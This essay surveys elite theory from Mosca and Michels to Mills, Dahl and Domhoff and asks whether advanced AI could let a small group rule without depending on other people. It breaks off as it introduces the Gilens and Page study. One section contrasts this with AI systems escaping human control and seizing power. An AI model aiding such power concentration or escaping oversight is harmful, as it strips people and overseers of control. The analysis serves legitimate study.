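# Could AI concentrate power in a closed and detached elite?

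## The question, the terms and the argument

Elite theory, a school of political sociology, explains government by studying the few people who hold most of the power. Gaetano Mosca, Vilfredo Pareto and Robert Michels founded it between the 1880s and the 1910s. Its best-known American version dates from 1956, when the sociologist C. Wright Mills described a "power elite" at the top of the corporations, the executive branch and the military. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently raised a related worry. Rulers have always needed other people to work, fight, pay taxes and carry out orders. If machines could do enough of this, a small group might keep power without those people, admit only the newcomers it wanted, and lose touch with everyone else. The question is whether advanced AI could bring that about.

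### Terms

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the German sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the extent to which an actor can secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. An elite consists of the people whose positions or resources let them shape major decisions far more than others can. The term implies no praise and covers generals and newspaper owners as well as ministers.

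A class is a group of people who share a place in the economy, such as those who own companies or those who live on wages. A ruling class is an economic class that also rules politically. Proving that a ruling class exists therefore takes more than proving that an elite exists, because one must show that the few who govern are the owners. Mosca's English translator wrote "ruling class", but "elite" is closer to what Mosca meant, because he included warriors, priests and officials as well as the rich. Oligarchy means rule by a few, and Michels applied the term to parties and trade unions as well as to states.

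Pluralism is the rival view that power is spread among competing groups, none of which prevails on most issues. Pluralists can grant that each group has its own elite, but they deny that these elites form a single one.

Social closure is the practice by which a group keeps advantages to itself by restricting who may join, as a profession does when it limits the number of licences. Elite closure is the same practice at the top, so that positions of power pass mainly to people whom the elite selects or raises. (Linguists use "elite closure" for something narrower, an elite's use of language to exclude people who do not command it.)

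### The reasoning of the founders

In *Elementi di scienza politica*, Mosca divides every society, from the barely civilised to the most advanced, into a few who govern and many who obey, an idea he first stated in 1884. He thought this division is hard to see because one person usually stands at the top and popular anger sometimes influences policy. But no head of state can govern without a large class of people to carry out his orders and make others respect them. He can ruin one or several members of that class. If he destroyed all of it, he would have to replace it at once or lose his power. A successful revolt also leaves a few in charge, because an organised minority has to emerge from the crowd and take over the work of governing.

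Mosca argued that the many put up with the few because the few are organised. Each member of an unorganised majority stands alone against the whole of the organised minority. A hundred people who act together will beat a thousand whom they can take on one at a time, and the hundred can act together more easily because there are fewer of them. He inferred that the larger the political community, the smaller the share of it that the governing minority needs to be, and the harder it is for the majority to organise a response.

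Mosca's reasoning is sound as long as the majority stays unorganised, but it doesn't establish how many organised minorities there are. A country where employers, unions and parties all organise and fight one another meets his condition, and it is also what a pluralist would expect.

According to Mosca, members of such a group usually have, or have inherited, some quality that their society prizes. At first this is skill in war, and later it is wealth, religious authority or learning. He used Poland as an example of how such a group can form gradually. Tribal chiefs there chose some men to fight, excused them from farm work and let them keep their share of the harvest. Some peasants refused the exemption because they did not want to fight. Over time the fighters became nobles and took everything the cultivators produced beyond what they needed to survive. When cultivators tried to flee, the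 nobles bound them to the land by force.

Mosca's *On the Ruling Class* (1939), an English version of later sections of the same chapter, adds that all ruling classes tend to become "hereditary in fact if not in law". Open examinations do not prevent this, since most families cannot pay for the long preparation and many candidates lack relatives who could guide them. Elections do not prevent it either, and Mosca pointed to the sons, nephews and sons-in-law of deputies who sat in the English, French and Italian parliaments.

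Yet these groups do fall. He argues that a ruling class declines when its talents, or the services it provides, matter less to the society around it. The Roman aristocracy declined once it was no longer the only source of senior officers and provincial governors, and the Venetian nobility declined once its members stopped commanding the galleys. New wealth, knowledge or religion changes which abilities matter, and people who have those abilities rise.

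Pareto, an Italian economist turned sociologist, put decay at the centre of his theory. In his view, a minority always rules, and history is the story of one elite replacing another, which he called the circulation of elites. New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2017) reports that he considered each elite's decline a "physiological" law. P2P Foundation's *Pareto's Theory on Cycles of Elite Succession* describes the steps. Strong, proud people seize power. To keep it, they learn guile and flexibility and admit able, ambitious people from below. Eventually the solidarity and ideals that made them strong are diluted, they lose confidence in themselves as rulers, and a new elite replaces them. Pareto called history a graveyard of aristocracies. Aristocracies have tried to last through heredity, nepotism, privileged schooling and co-optation, but according to Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto’s Sociology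 of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026), he thought none of these worked in the long run.

Stated like this, the law has no timescale. It would still hold if an elite lasted three hundred years before it fell, but that would not comfort the people who lived under that elite. The law is also a generalization from the past, so it holds only while its causes do. Ambitious outsiders must have something the elite lacks, and the elite must lose its resolve.

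Michels started from the obvious reply to Mosca, that a majority which loses because it is disorganised should organise. His test case was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party in the world with a million members. He knew it from the inside, having been an active member in 1902–07 according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). Michels's *Oligarchy* (1970), a set of excerpts from his *Political Parties* of 1911, begins by conceding that organisation is the only weapon the weak have. But ten thousand people cannot meet as often as a party needs decisions, even with much better means of communication, and they cannot settle every dispute in person, so they appoint delegates.

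At first the members control these delegates closely. Some early English unions chose them by rotation or by lot. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, the chief needed four-fifths of the votes, and a negotiator had to carry a written authority signed by every member. Then the work comes to include law, public speaking and parliamentary procedure, and members can no longer leave the choice to chance. They pick able people, who get better with practice, and after some years nobody else can do the job. The German party opened a school in Berlin in 1906 to train its officials. Of 141 students whom Michels counted for 1910–11, 52 were already long-time employees of the movement, 49 found posts in it directly after the course, and 40 went back to manual labour.

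Indispensable leaders can threaten to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian chamber resigned after disavowing a general strike against the views of their rank and file. Voters re-elected all but three of them. Long tenure turns leaders into what Michels called a closed caste, and in some German localities they nominated one another in turn as delegates to the party congress. Michels summarized his argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy," which became famous as the iron law of oligarchy.

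The label "iron law" is stronger than what Michels wrote. He granted that members who cannot do without leaders can still replace them, and that any capable member may rise, so the old leaders watch opinion below them. Usually they absorb the challenge. When the party and union leaders could not suppress the Young Socialist movement, they set up a committee to guide it and gave themselves eight of the twelve seats. His evidence also relies on a party he described as more solidly built than any other socialist party, which is where one would expect leaders to dominate most. Jacobin credits him with finding at least a tendency for professional functionaries to dominate large parties, which seems the safer reading.

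Political scientists have usually seen all three men as conservatives who wanted to restrain popular participation. *Democratic Elitism* (2025) disputes this. It argues that they feared people who equate democracy with elections would expect too much of elections and lose faith in them, and that their work can help anyone who worries about the rich capturing government. Piano (2020) had already titled the part of her Chicago thesis on the three men "Pessimism Constrains Plutocracy". The dispute is about their motives and has little bearing on whether their descriptions are right.

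### Five premises

Joined to recent writing on AI, these ideas yield an argument with five premises.

1. A small group holds the decisive positions in a society and acts together often enough to rule.
2. The group controls who joins it.
3. What limited such groups in the past was their dependence on other people, that is, their need for other people's work, taxes, obedience or consent.
4. Advanced AI reduces that dependence, and few people control advanced AI.
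5. The group becomes detached from the people and the systems under it.

The conclusion is that power rests with a closed group that others cannot remove.

The premise about joint rule is stronger than what Mosca proved, since he left room for several rival minorities. It requires only enough agreement on the large decisions, not a conspiracy. Mosca and Michels offer more evidence on control over entry than on any other point. Pareto expected trouble here, because the newcomers who keep an elite capable also dilute it.

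Rulers' dependence on others has two layers, which are often confused. Mosca's ruler depends on the officers and officials who carry out his orders. The ruler and the officials together depend on the population that feeds and pays them. Stead and Hobbs distinguish the two layers. They write that heads of state have had to rely on a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn on them, while ordinary people have had leverage because they work, buy goods, serve in the armed forces and must cooperate for government to function. AI could weaken both kinds of dependence. It is less certain that dependence was the only limit on rulers, or even the main one. Rivalry within the elite, law and religious belief may have restrained them too, and these would not automatically disappear if rulers no longer needed workers.

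The argument depends on a premise that combines two claims about AI, that it makes rulers less dependent on their subjects and that only a few people control it. Both are needed. Cheap systems that anyone could run might make rulers less dependent on their subjects, but the subjects would have the same tools. A few firms might control systems that still required millions of willing workers and customers, who would keep their leverage.

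*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) joins the two claims by describing a world in which machines break the mutual dependence between capital and labour. Elites then have no reason to pay for public education or a basic income, and some cut their ties with the masses and retreat into "isolated palace households". Michels had already noticed a milder detachment in party leaders whose parliamentary work took them further and further from their electors. The conclusion does not strictly require detachment, since a closed group that nobody could remove might be attentive and well informed. Detachment affects how badly such a group would rule, but it could also bring the group down if it misunderstood its own systems and made serious mistakes.

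In late 2026, "advanced AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies train at great cost and which write software, analyse documents and work on research problems. An AI agent is one of these models given a goal and a set of tools. It plans, runs programs, searches the web, checks its results and can work for a long time without a person approving each step. Carvalho called agents the "imminent phase" in January 2025, and companies now use them in ordinary work, though people still set the aims and often have to step in. His scenario assumes artificial general intelligence, by which he means models that perform as well as any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks. But the argument requires only systems that can replace enough of the particular people a ruling group depends on.

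### Escaped systems and seizures of power

In the argument about elites, AI systems obey the people who control them, and the danger comes from those people. Much of the public fear about AI is instead about systems that escape human control and pursue aims nobody gave them. Carvalho illustrates the difference with a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt ends up governing the United States. He interprets the yogurt as the human elite that the AI revolution may produce, though most viewers think it represents AI, and he asks who will control those who control the AI. He presents such an elite as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, rather than a forecast.

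The argument also differs from the worry that one leader will seize power. A coup happens on a particular day and usually breaks the law, whereas a closed elite could form over decades through lawful appointments, mergers and contracts, with elections held on schedule. Stead and Hobbs list coups as one route to extreme concentration, alongside democratic backsliding and corporate capture of governing bodies. Their definition covers both a single actor and a small group. They are concerned with whether the resulting order sustains itself and whether anyone can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

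Rule by a closed elite and rule by one person are closer than they look, however. Mosca stressed that a ruler depends on the officers and ministers beneath him, and they have been safe from him as a group because he could not govern without them. If loyal AI systems can carry out his orders, he can dispense with his generals as well as his taxpayers. After an elite stops needing the people, one of its members might therefore stop needing the rest of the elite. A closed elite can last only if AI reduces the need for the many without also removing the need for the few who share power.

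## Mills's account of the power elite

Mosca found a governing minority in every society, but Mills (1956) made a narrower claim in *The Power Elite*. He argued that in the United States since the Second World War, the people who ran the largest corporations, the executive branch and the armed forces had drawn together and now made the most consequential decisions. He denied that a ruling class or an omnipotent elite shapes events in all periods and nations, and he thought such claims were usually tautologies. According to Who Rules America?, a website about research on power structures, the earlier elite theorists looked down on ordinary people and took elites to be inevitable, while Mills believed that a more equal and participatory society was possible.

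### The command posts and the levels below them

Mills defined the power elite by position, as the political, economic and military circles that share decisions "having at least national consequences". These circles overlap without forming a single body, and their members hold the command posts, his term for the top positions in the major institutions. To show why position matters, he argued that the hundred most powerful, the hundred richest and the hundred most celebrated Americans would be powerless, poor and unknown if separated from their posts, staff, money and publicity. He also counted a failure to act as a decision, since it may affect more people than anything the person does on purpose.

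He chose these three institutions because each had grown and centralised. Two or three hundred giant corporations now dominated an economy that small producers had once shared. A strong federal executive had taken over powers that several dozen states used to hold. The military, once small and distrusted, had become the largest and most expensive part of government. Families, churches and schools mostly adapted to what these three did. Growth also tied the three together. When firms were small, many could fail and the effects stayed local. By the 1950s the government could not let a key corporation collapse in a slump, so officials took an interest in business decisions and executives in government ones.

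Mills defines the elite partly as whoever decides national events, to the extent that anyone does, so any country where people decide such events has an elite by definition. Mills knew this and warned against confusing the definition with a theory of how much the elite controls. He also admitted that the elite's boundary is a choice, because one can draw it so low that the elite disappears or so high that only a tiny circle remains. His claim that these decision-makers are few, closely connected and concentrated in those three institutions could still be wrong.

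Mills placed Congress, the pressure groups and the upper classes of towns and regions in the middle levels of power, below the elite. He accepted much of the pluralist picture at these levels, where interests bargain and block one another, and he called the result a "semi-organized stalemate". He argued that Congress had sunk to this level as the executive took the lead even in legislation.

Mills drew his evidence from the careers of top officials. In the generation of 1789–1801, 81 per cent of them had served in a state legislature, compared with 14 per cent in the Eisenhower administration, which held office when he wrote. He counted 53 people in charge of executive decisions under Eisenhower, of whom only 14 had made their careers in party politics or government. The other 39 were what he called political outsiders, and 30 of them had close financial or professional ties to corporations.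 The secretary of state was a leading corporate lawyer, the secretary of the treasury was a director of more than thirty corporations, and the secretary of defense was a former president of General Motors. However, the share of top officials who had risen mainly through elections increased from 28 per cent in 1933–53 to 36 per cent under Eisenhower, so the decline of elected politicians was less steady than Mills suggested.

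Mills accepted that the pluralists were right about the middle levels of power, which made his thesis harder to refute. If a researcher showed that unions, farmers and manufacturers had fought over a bill in Congress and none had won, Mills could reply that the bill was a middle-level matter. That reply is fair only if he can say beforehand which decisions belong at the top. His examples of top-level decisions were mostly about war, such as the atomic bombing of Japan and the intervention in Korea.

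Mills saw a mass society emerging at the bottom, a population that was ceasing to form a public. In a public, he wrote, about as many people express opinions as receive them, and they can answer back at once. Their discussion can lead to effective action, even against the authorities, and the authorities do not intrude on it. In a mass, a few people address many through the media, and their listeners have little chance to reply. The authorities control the channels through which opinion could become action, and their agents penetrate the population. Mills thought the United States was moving towards this condition but had not fully reached it.

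In the same book, he wrote that people who hold power that formally belongs to the public usually rely on manipulation, trying to make it appear that the people made the decision. In a 1957 lecture Mills went further and said that many great decisions, especially international ones, had not needed mass persuasion because the public learned of them only afterwards. He also thought that celebrities and noisy middle-level politicians drew attention away from the elite. The New Republic's *Whatever Happened to the Power Elite?* reports a 1966 Gallup poll in which only 14 per cent of respondents named big business as the biggest threat to the country's future, while 48 per cent named big government. That result fits his picture of a distracted population, but it would also fit if business had less power than he believed.

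Mills said less about why an elite needs the people at the bottom, though some of his remarks on the corporation come close to the present argument about AI. He expected closed-circuit television and electronic calculators to let a head office control scattered plants, and automation to remove much of the human control that production still required. Executives would then run "great mechanical organizations using fewer and fewer people", a phrase he took from Business Week. He didn't think this was inevitable, and in these remarks he drew no conclusion about its effect on workers' bargaining power.

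### Five epochs

Mills divided American history into five epochs and argued that the unity of the people at the top varied across them. In the first, from the Revolution through the presidency of John Adams, much the same people led in business, politics, the military and polite society. One man could be a legislator and a merchant, or a soldier and a surveyor, and move easily between roles.

In Mills's account, the elite's earlier unity dissolved between Jefferson and Lincoln. Many people owned property and made economic decisions, the new party system had its own elite, and the top groups overlapped only loosely. No small clique dominated the economy, much less politics. Mills therefore granted that the pluralist view had once been roughly true, but he objected that writers of his own day, quoting Tocqueville, compared the Soviet Union of the 1950s with the America of a century earlier.

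Corporations dominated the third epoch. Mills dated its formal beginning to the congressional elections of 1866 and its consolidation to 1886, when the Supreme Court declared that the Fourteenth Amendment protected corporations. It lasted until the First World War. The Morgan banking interests alone held 341 directorships in 112 corporations, whose total capitalization of over $22 billion was more than three times the assessed value of all real and personal property in New England. Business interests bought senators and judges outright. Yet Mills did not see this as a power elite like that of the 1950s, because the military had only a marginal role and businessmen exploited the government without joining its leadership.

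Under the New Deal in the 1930s, business had to compete for influence with farmers and newly organised unions. Roosevelt gave way to some demands and sidestepped others, and no group controlled the government for long. Business remained a major power, but politicians mainly ran the system.

The fifth epoch began with the Second World War. Executives came to Washington to direct war production and kept their leading role there afterwards. The elite's attention moved from unemployment at home to conflict abroad. The country had few established ways to debate foreign affairs democratically, which allowed the power elite to grow. Of the three circles, the military gained the most and the professional politicians lost the most.

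Apart from the Morgan figures, Mills gave almost no numbers for these epochs, so readers cannot tell how much more united the elite of 1956 was than the bankers of 1900. He thought elite unity came from small scale in the 1790s, from finance around 1900 and from preparation for war in the 1950s. It also loosened twice without a revolution against the constitutional order, once when property was widespread and once when farmers and workers organised. Both times, people outside the elite had some leverage through their land or labour, and according to the argument about AI, they would lose this kind of leverage.

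### Three grounds of unity

Mills gave three reasons why the separate circles of the 1950s acted together. He treated the coinciding interests of their institutions as the basic one. A general who wants weapons and an executive who wants to sell them will favour the same budget even if they have never met. Between 1940 and 1944 the government placed about $175 billion of prime supply contracts with private corporations. Two-thirds of this went to the top hundred firms, and almost a third to only ten. After the war, leaders described the military threat as an emergency with no foreseeable end, so the orders could continue.

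The next reason was that the members were alike and moved between the circles. They had similar origins and schooling, belonged to the same clubs and sat on the same boards. Mills gave more weight to the standards by which each circle admitted and promoted people. Similar standards produce similar people, even from mixed backgrounds. Movement between institutions then leads to more movement. A corporation that deals with the Pentagon benefits from promoting a man who has worked there, and a politician who depends on corporations benefits from choosing someone with business experience.

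Mills thought the inner core of the elite consisted of people who had held commanding roles in more than one institution, such as a wartime general who later joins a corporate board. It also included corporate lawyers and investment bankers who acted as go-betweens. He mentioned the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which had close relations with the federal securities regulator, and Chase National Bank, which exchanged executives with the World Bank. John J. McCloy was president of the World Bank before he became chairman of Chase in 1953, and a former Chase vice-president succeeded him at the World Bank.

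The remaining ground was explicit coordination. Once members of the elite saw that they could pursue their interests more easily together, some did so deliberately. They mostly worked through existing organisations but created new ones where none existed, and Mills gave the National Security Council as an example of a new one. He insisted that coordination was neither total nor continuous and that no plot had created the elite. He added that there was reason to suspect, but no proof, that part of the elite remained out of sight. That suspicion deserves little weight, because outsiders could not distinguish well-hidden coordination from no coordination, and the rest of his case does not depend on it.

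Mills acknowledged that the power elite had factions, but judged that its common interests and internal discipline were stronger. The army, navy and air force quarrelled, and there were rival cliques within the armed services. Among businessmen, an old guard defended narrow company interests against more flexible colleagues who had learned to live with the New Deal and the unions. Mills did not measure how strong these divisions were, or how strong the common interests and discipline were.

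### Where the members came from

Mills's best numbers are on social origins. He collected information on 275 of the richest Americans from three generations, about ninety in each, all with fortunes of about $30 million or more.

| | Richest of 1900 | Richest of 1925 | Richest of 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From upper-class families | 39% | 56% | 68% |
| From lower-class families | 39% | 12% | 9% |
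| College graduates | 31% | 57% | 68% |

Middle-class families supplied the remaining two or three in ten each time. The self-made millionaire was thus a real figure in 1900 but rare by 1950.

Corporate executives also came mostly from comfortable homes. Of the top executives of 1950, 57 per cent were sons of businessmen and 14 per cent were sons of professionals. Around 1900, when they were starting life, only 8 per cent of working men were in business and 3 per cent in the professions. Another 12 per cent of the executives were sons of wage workers or lower office staff, groups that then made up almost 60 per cent of working men. Only 6 per cent of the executives had reached the top as entrepreneurs, down from 36 per cent two generations earlier, while 68 per cent had climbed within and between corporate hierarchies.

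Generals and admirals came mainly from the upper-middle class, and few came from the working class. Mills thought origins mattered less for them because military training replaces so much of a recruit's earlier character. Across all the circles, he thought most of the elite came from, at most, the upper third of the income and occupational scale. These figures show a strong bias in recruitment, but a third of the country is a large pool, so they don't show that the elite was closed.

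Mills also warned against inferring an elite's policies from its members' social origins. People of high birth may speak for the poor, and self-made people may serve inherited wealth. Some politicians represent a group they neither belong to nor profit from, and others hold their posts because of expert knowledge. Mills thought the decisive question was who applies the test for admission. He wrote that if 90 per cent of the elite were sons of wage workers but existing members still chose newcomers by the same criteria, one could not infer that the newcomers had risen by merit. An elite can control entry while drawing its members from every level of society, so diversity of background is a poor test of whether it is closed.

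### Neither an aristocracy nor a ruling class

Mills denied that the United States had an aristocracy, meaning a governing group with hereditary membership. The country never had a feudal period, so no established nobility stood above its businessmen or competed with them for prestige. No small set of great families consistently filled the top positions in all three institutions, and the elite's membership and boundaries shifted. Families did pass down wealth, as his figures show, but a rich heir still needed a place in or near a major institution to exercise much power.

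Mills rejected the term "ruling class" because it assumes that the owners also govern. He thought this might be true at some times and false at others, and he did not want his choice of term to settle the question. He also thought the term gave politicians too little independence and omitted the military. In his account, the leaders of each institution had noticeable autonomy and carried out the largest decisions only through often uneasy coalitions.

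Calling the elite a social class also claims more than Mills did. A social class in this sense is a group whose members recognise one another as equals, mix socially, marry one another and often pass their place to their children. Mills said his definition should leave open whether the holders of command posts belonged to such a class or came from one, because that needed investigation. He did conclude that class consciousness was stronger among the elite than anywhere else in America, but he meant this psychologically, in that members cared only about the opinion of people whom their own circle accepted. Anyone who predicts that AI will create a new ruling social class must therefore show that its controllers form a lasting group with a shared social life, and that this group governs. A handful of people who run powerful companies could meet Mills's definition of a power elite without meeting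 either condition.

### The higher immorality

Mills accused this elite of what he called "the higher immorality", which included corruption. He attributed it to the institutions themselves, which shaped and rewarded people in ways that weakened their sense of personal responsibility, rather than to bad people getting into sound institutions. Those already at the top chose their successors, so an ambitious person had to please them, and success had no firm connection with virtue or ability. A young politician who rose fast needed, or soon acquired, "a somewhat blunted moral sensibility".

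Mills's charge holds even if everyone in the elite is honest. He was willing to assume that its members were honourable, but he said they lived by the codes of their own circles. He thought Charles Erwin Wilson, the General Motors president who became secretary of defense, was probably a man of solid integrity. But selling his shares could not make Wilson neutral, because his friends, training and whole working life were in the corporate world.

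Irresponsibility here means power that no one can hold to account. Most members of the elite had not come up through elections or a neutral civil service, the parties did not debate the main issues clearly, and no strong voluntary associations connected the public with decision-makers. Secrecy made the elite even less accountable. Mills wrote that all the decisions on making and using atomic weapons had gone ahead without genuine public debate, while officials hid or distorted the facts that debate needed. When reporters asked the secretary of defense about an opposition leader's criticism of defense policy, he asked whether they thought the man was an expert.

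Mills also called the elite mindless. He said they lived on briefings and memoranda, and he contrasted George Washington, who relaxed with Voltaire and Locke, with Eisenhower, who read cowboy tales and detective stories. In an afterword to the 2000 edition, Alan Wolfe separates the data-driven first ten chapters from the later ones, where Mills turned to outrage. Wolfe thinks the book lasts better as social science than as social criticism, partly because Mills condemned the decision-makers without saying what they should have done instead. Wolfe's criticism seems right about the charge of mindlessness, which rests largely on anecdotes. Mills's complaint about accountability is stronger, because one can check whether Congress and the public had the facts about a decision before officials made it.

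### What the account predicts

Mills tied the elite's unity to conditions after 1940, above all a lasting military threat. His reasoning implies that the circles would separate again if those conditions faded. While the conditions last, his account has three consequences that a researcher could look for.

If Mills's account is right, the corporations, the executive branch and the military should share personnel. Many people in top posts should have held senior positions in another of the three institutions, and go-betweens from law and finance should turn up repeatedly. This part of the account would fail if most leaders spent their whole careers in one institution. Shared directors on company boards are weaker evidence, and they have become less common since Mills's time. Mills wrote that firms can coordinate policy without sharing directors and can share directors without coordinating policy.

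If Mills is right, the elite should also agree on the largest decisions, or at least settle its disagreements internally. He gives an example from 1954, when Admiral Radford proposed bombing around Dienbienphu, where Vietnamese forces had surrounded a French garrison. In his telling, members of a small circle disagreed about the proposal and settled the matter among themselves by rejecting it. The political scientist Robert Dahl soon objected that Mills had not examined enough decisions to establish such a pattern. A fair test would list the large decisions in advance, because otherwise a defender of Mills could dismiss any decision the elite lost as a middle-level matter.

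If Mills was right, influence from below should be weak on those same decisions. We can test this by looking at cases in which most voters, the unions or a majority in Congress opposed what the heads of the three institutions wanted. When the public and the elite agreed, the outcome would have been the same whoever had the power. If the opponents regularly won on war, military spending or the basic direction of the economy, Mills was wrong about who held power.

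## Whether a power elite exists

Robert Dahl objected that theories like Mills's not only lacked evidence but could also be made almost impossible to disprove. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), he wrote that many people believe "they" run things, whether "they" are the old families, the bankers or a party boss. If a researcher shows that a town's visible leaders do not form a ruling elite, a defender of this belief can reply that a hidden group stands behind them. If the researcher then shows that this group does not rule either, the defender can place another group behind it, and so on forever.

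Dahl tried to block this retreat by setting three conditions for anyone who claims that an elite rules. They must define the group clearly enough for a critic to check who belongs to it. They must take a fair sample of important decisions on which the group and its likely rivals wanted different things. And they must show that the group regularly got its way on those decisions. The disagreement is necessary because when both sides want the same thing, the outcome doesn't show which of them had the power.

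Domhoff (2007) reports in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research* that Dahl found it "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that neither Mills nor the sociologist Floyd Hunter had seriously examined a range of specific cases. Hunter had studied Atlanta by asking well-informed residents who was powerful, then interviewing the people they named. Mills had looked at who held the top posts. According to Domhoff, a sociologist who has spent decades defending and revising Mills's approach, the pluralists ridiculed both methods and considered the study of decisions the best method.

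The charge of endless retreat hardly applies to Mills's main thesis, because he named posts whose holders anyone could look up. The charge about cases does apply, since he picked his examples rather than sampling them. But Dahl's test is harder to use than it looks. Domhoff points out that researchers can seldom tell who won a decision until archives open or participants talk. Until then they have to rely on politicians, who claim credit and blur what happened to keep their various supporters happy.

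### New Haven and Atlanta

Dahl did his own study in New Haven, Connecticut, published in 1961 as *Who Governs?* Domhoff notes that Dahl chose the city because its competitive two-party system made it a better small-scale model of national politics than most cities. Dahl examined urban redevelopment, the public schools and party nominations, and traced who had started or blocked each major proposal. He found that hardly anyone except the mayor had influence in more than one of these fields. He regarded the few business leaders who took part in redevelopment as figureheads.

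Domhoff later re-examined the case using new interviews, documents that Dahl could not see, and Dahl's own interviews, which Dahl shared with him in 1975. He concluded that New Haven fitted a pattern found in other American cities, in which landowners and their allies dominate local government. They want the city to grow because more intensive use of land raises its value. Their usual opponents are neighbourhoods that dislike high-rises and motorways, while building unions often side with the landowners in the hope of jobs. The papers of Mayor Richard Lee and his chief aide, which became available around 2000, showed that Yale University had done even more than Domhoff first thought to get federal money for the city in time.

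Hunter's work on Atlanta also held up better than the pluralists expected. The political scientist Clarence Stone later studied the city's decisions, as Dahl had demanded, and Domhoff judges that Stone's results largely vindicated Hunter. Other researchers used Hunter's interview method in dozens of places and usually heard that big businessmen and corporate lawyers were at the centre of local power. In two studies that compared American with foreign cities, business leaders were less prominent abroad, so the method can produce different answers in different places.

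The two accounts of New Haven conflict less than Dahl and Domhoff suggest. Domhoff's evidence is about redevelopment, so it is compatible with Dahl's finding that other people controlled the schools and political nominations. Landowners may have had little reason to care about either. If so, they controlled the decisions that affected their money and left the rest to others. They would then have had less power than a governing class, but more than Dahl thought. Neither result settles Mills's thesis, which also covers military and foreign policy decisions that cities don't make.

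### Decisions that never reach a vote

Dahl defined power as the ability to make someone do something they would not otherwise do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that this definition leaves out the power to keep a matter off the agenda. In a town that depends on one steel mill, nobody on the council will propose restricting its smoke if they all expect the mill to close as a result. The mill's owner then wins without doing anything, and a researcher who checks the council's votes will find no decision to study. Steven Lukes added in the 1970s that people can also have power over what others want. If the townspeople come to see smoke as a sign of prosperity, there is no grievance to keep off the agenda. Political scientists call these the "faces of power".

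The reply weakens Dahl's test, because a fair sample of recorded decisions may still be a biased sample of the matters people cared about. It also brings back the problem Dahl complained of, since a believer can say that the elite suppressed any issue nobody raises and caused any contentment people seem to feel. To avoid this problem, a researcher needs separate evidence, such as a memo that shows the threat or a similar town without a dominant mill where the council did act.

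Pluralists have also relied on unseen influence. *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*, a 1966 article by Jack Walker, recounts their argument that ordinary voters have indirect influence because elected officials keep voters' likely reactions in mind. If that is true, a citizen who never writes a letter still affects policy. This influence is no easier to observe than the mill owner's silent veto, but if it exists, policy should follow what most citizens want, and researchers can check whether it does.

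Domhoff believes that a corporate elite dominates American government, but he rejects the idea that it controls what people want. He thinks public opinion is much more independent than that, and that corporate publicity mostly confuses an issue until people move on. In his view, workers' lack of organisation explains why they seldom challenge the elite better than their beliefs do. He does not consider agenda control an obstacle to studying power, since a full study would cover it.

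Dahl later moved some way towards his critics. In 1976 he and Charles Lindblom accepted that business has a "privileged position" in a market economy. Companies decide whether to invest, and politicians who want to stay in office must give them reasons to do so. Lindblom thought this explained the power of business, even if business leaders had no common schooling, clubs or secret coordination. Domhoff objects that this explanation leaves out workers, who may strike or occupy a factory, as they did in the 1930s. Owners then need a government that will protect their property. Still, if Lindblom is even partly right, business can hold a great deal of power without being an elite in Mills's sense, because each firm can withhold investment on its own.

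### Domhoff's version of the theory

No single measure of power is reliable, so Domhoff uses four. He asks who has most of what people value, such as wealth and income, who holds more than their share of key positions, who wins when groups contest a decision, and whom knowledgeable observers consider powerful. Mills had relied on wealth and positions. Pluralists answered that some wealth is accidental and that people in high posts may be figureheads. Domhoff thinks this is implausible when wealth is so unequal and corporate leaders have filled cabinet posts for decades. His point is fair, but the four measures are not wholly independent. An observer may call bankers powerful because they are rich and hold high office, in which case reputation adds little to the other measures.

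Domhoff also explains how the influence works, which Mills had mostly attributed to common interests and acquaintance. In what Domhoff calls the special-interest process, individual companies and industries use lobbyists, lawyers and trade associations to get what they want from congressional committees and regulators. Corporations win most of these contests, and when one loses, it usually loses to another industry. The political scientist Grant McConnell knew this in 1966 but still denied that business dominated the government, because he thought business was too fragmented to act together on general questions.

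Domhoff answers McConnell by pointing to the policy-planning process. Corporate leaders pay for and oversee foundations, think tanks and discussion groups, where they and hired experts work out policies for business as a whole. These policies reach the White House, Congress and the leading newspapers. The opinion-shaping process promotes them to the public, with the modest effect already described. The candidate-selection process works through donations, consultants and the well-paid jobs given to cooperative politicians when they retire. Donors do not always get their candidate elected. Money matters most in primaries, where a lack of it can end a campaign early.

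Unlike Mills, Domhoff puts the corporate rich at the centre of the power elite and sees the generals as junior partners, whom civilian leaders quickly dismiss if they disagree. He also thinks Mills neglected Congress and the parties. From the 1790s until fairly recently, Northern industrialists and financiers controlled the Republicans and their predecessors, while Southern planters and merchants controlled the Democrats. After 1938, Southern Democrats and Northern Republicans voted together to block bills they disliked, especially on labour. His elite is closer to a ruling class than Mills's, though Domhoff thinks power rests on organisations as well as class.

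He tests the picture on two laws that most of the corporate elite might have been expected to stop. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 legally protected industrial workers who formed unions. Southern Democrats could have blocked it, but they voted for it after its sponsors left out farm, seasonal and domestic workers, who made up most of the Southern labour force. They turned against the law when unions began to organise Black and white workers together. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed after Northern Republicans helped supply the 67 votes needed to end a Southern filibuster. Many corporate leaders had urged the Republicans to do so, fearing further disruption, falling property values in city centres, and embarrassment abroad during the Cold War.

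Domhoff grants that striking workers and the civil rights movement put these laws on the agenda and that liberals in Congress wrote them, but he claims the laws passed only because the Northern and Southern rich disagreed. If he is right, outsiders gain most when the people at the top are divided, and an elite's unity matters as much as its wealth. One weakness of this explanation is that any defeat for the elite can be attributed to a split, since someone rich is nearly always on the winning side. It would be more convincing if Domhoff could say before a vote how large a split has to be for outsiders to win.

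### The study of 1,779 policies

*Testing Theories of American Politics*, a statistical study by Gilens and Page (2014), comes closest to the array of cases that Dahl wanted. Gilens and Page used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. They used the answers to estimate support at the middle of the income distribution, representing the average citizen, and at the ninetieth percentile, representing the economic elite. They then checked whether the government adopted each change within four years.

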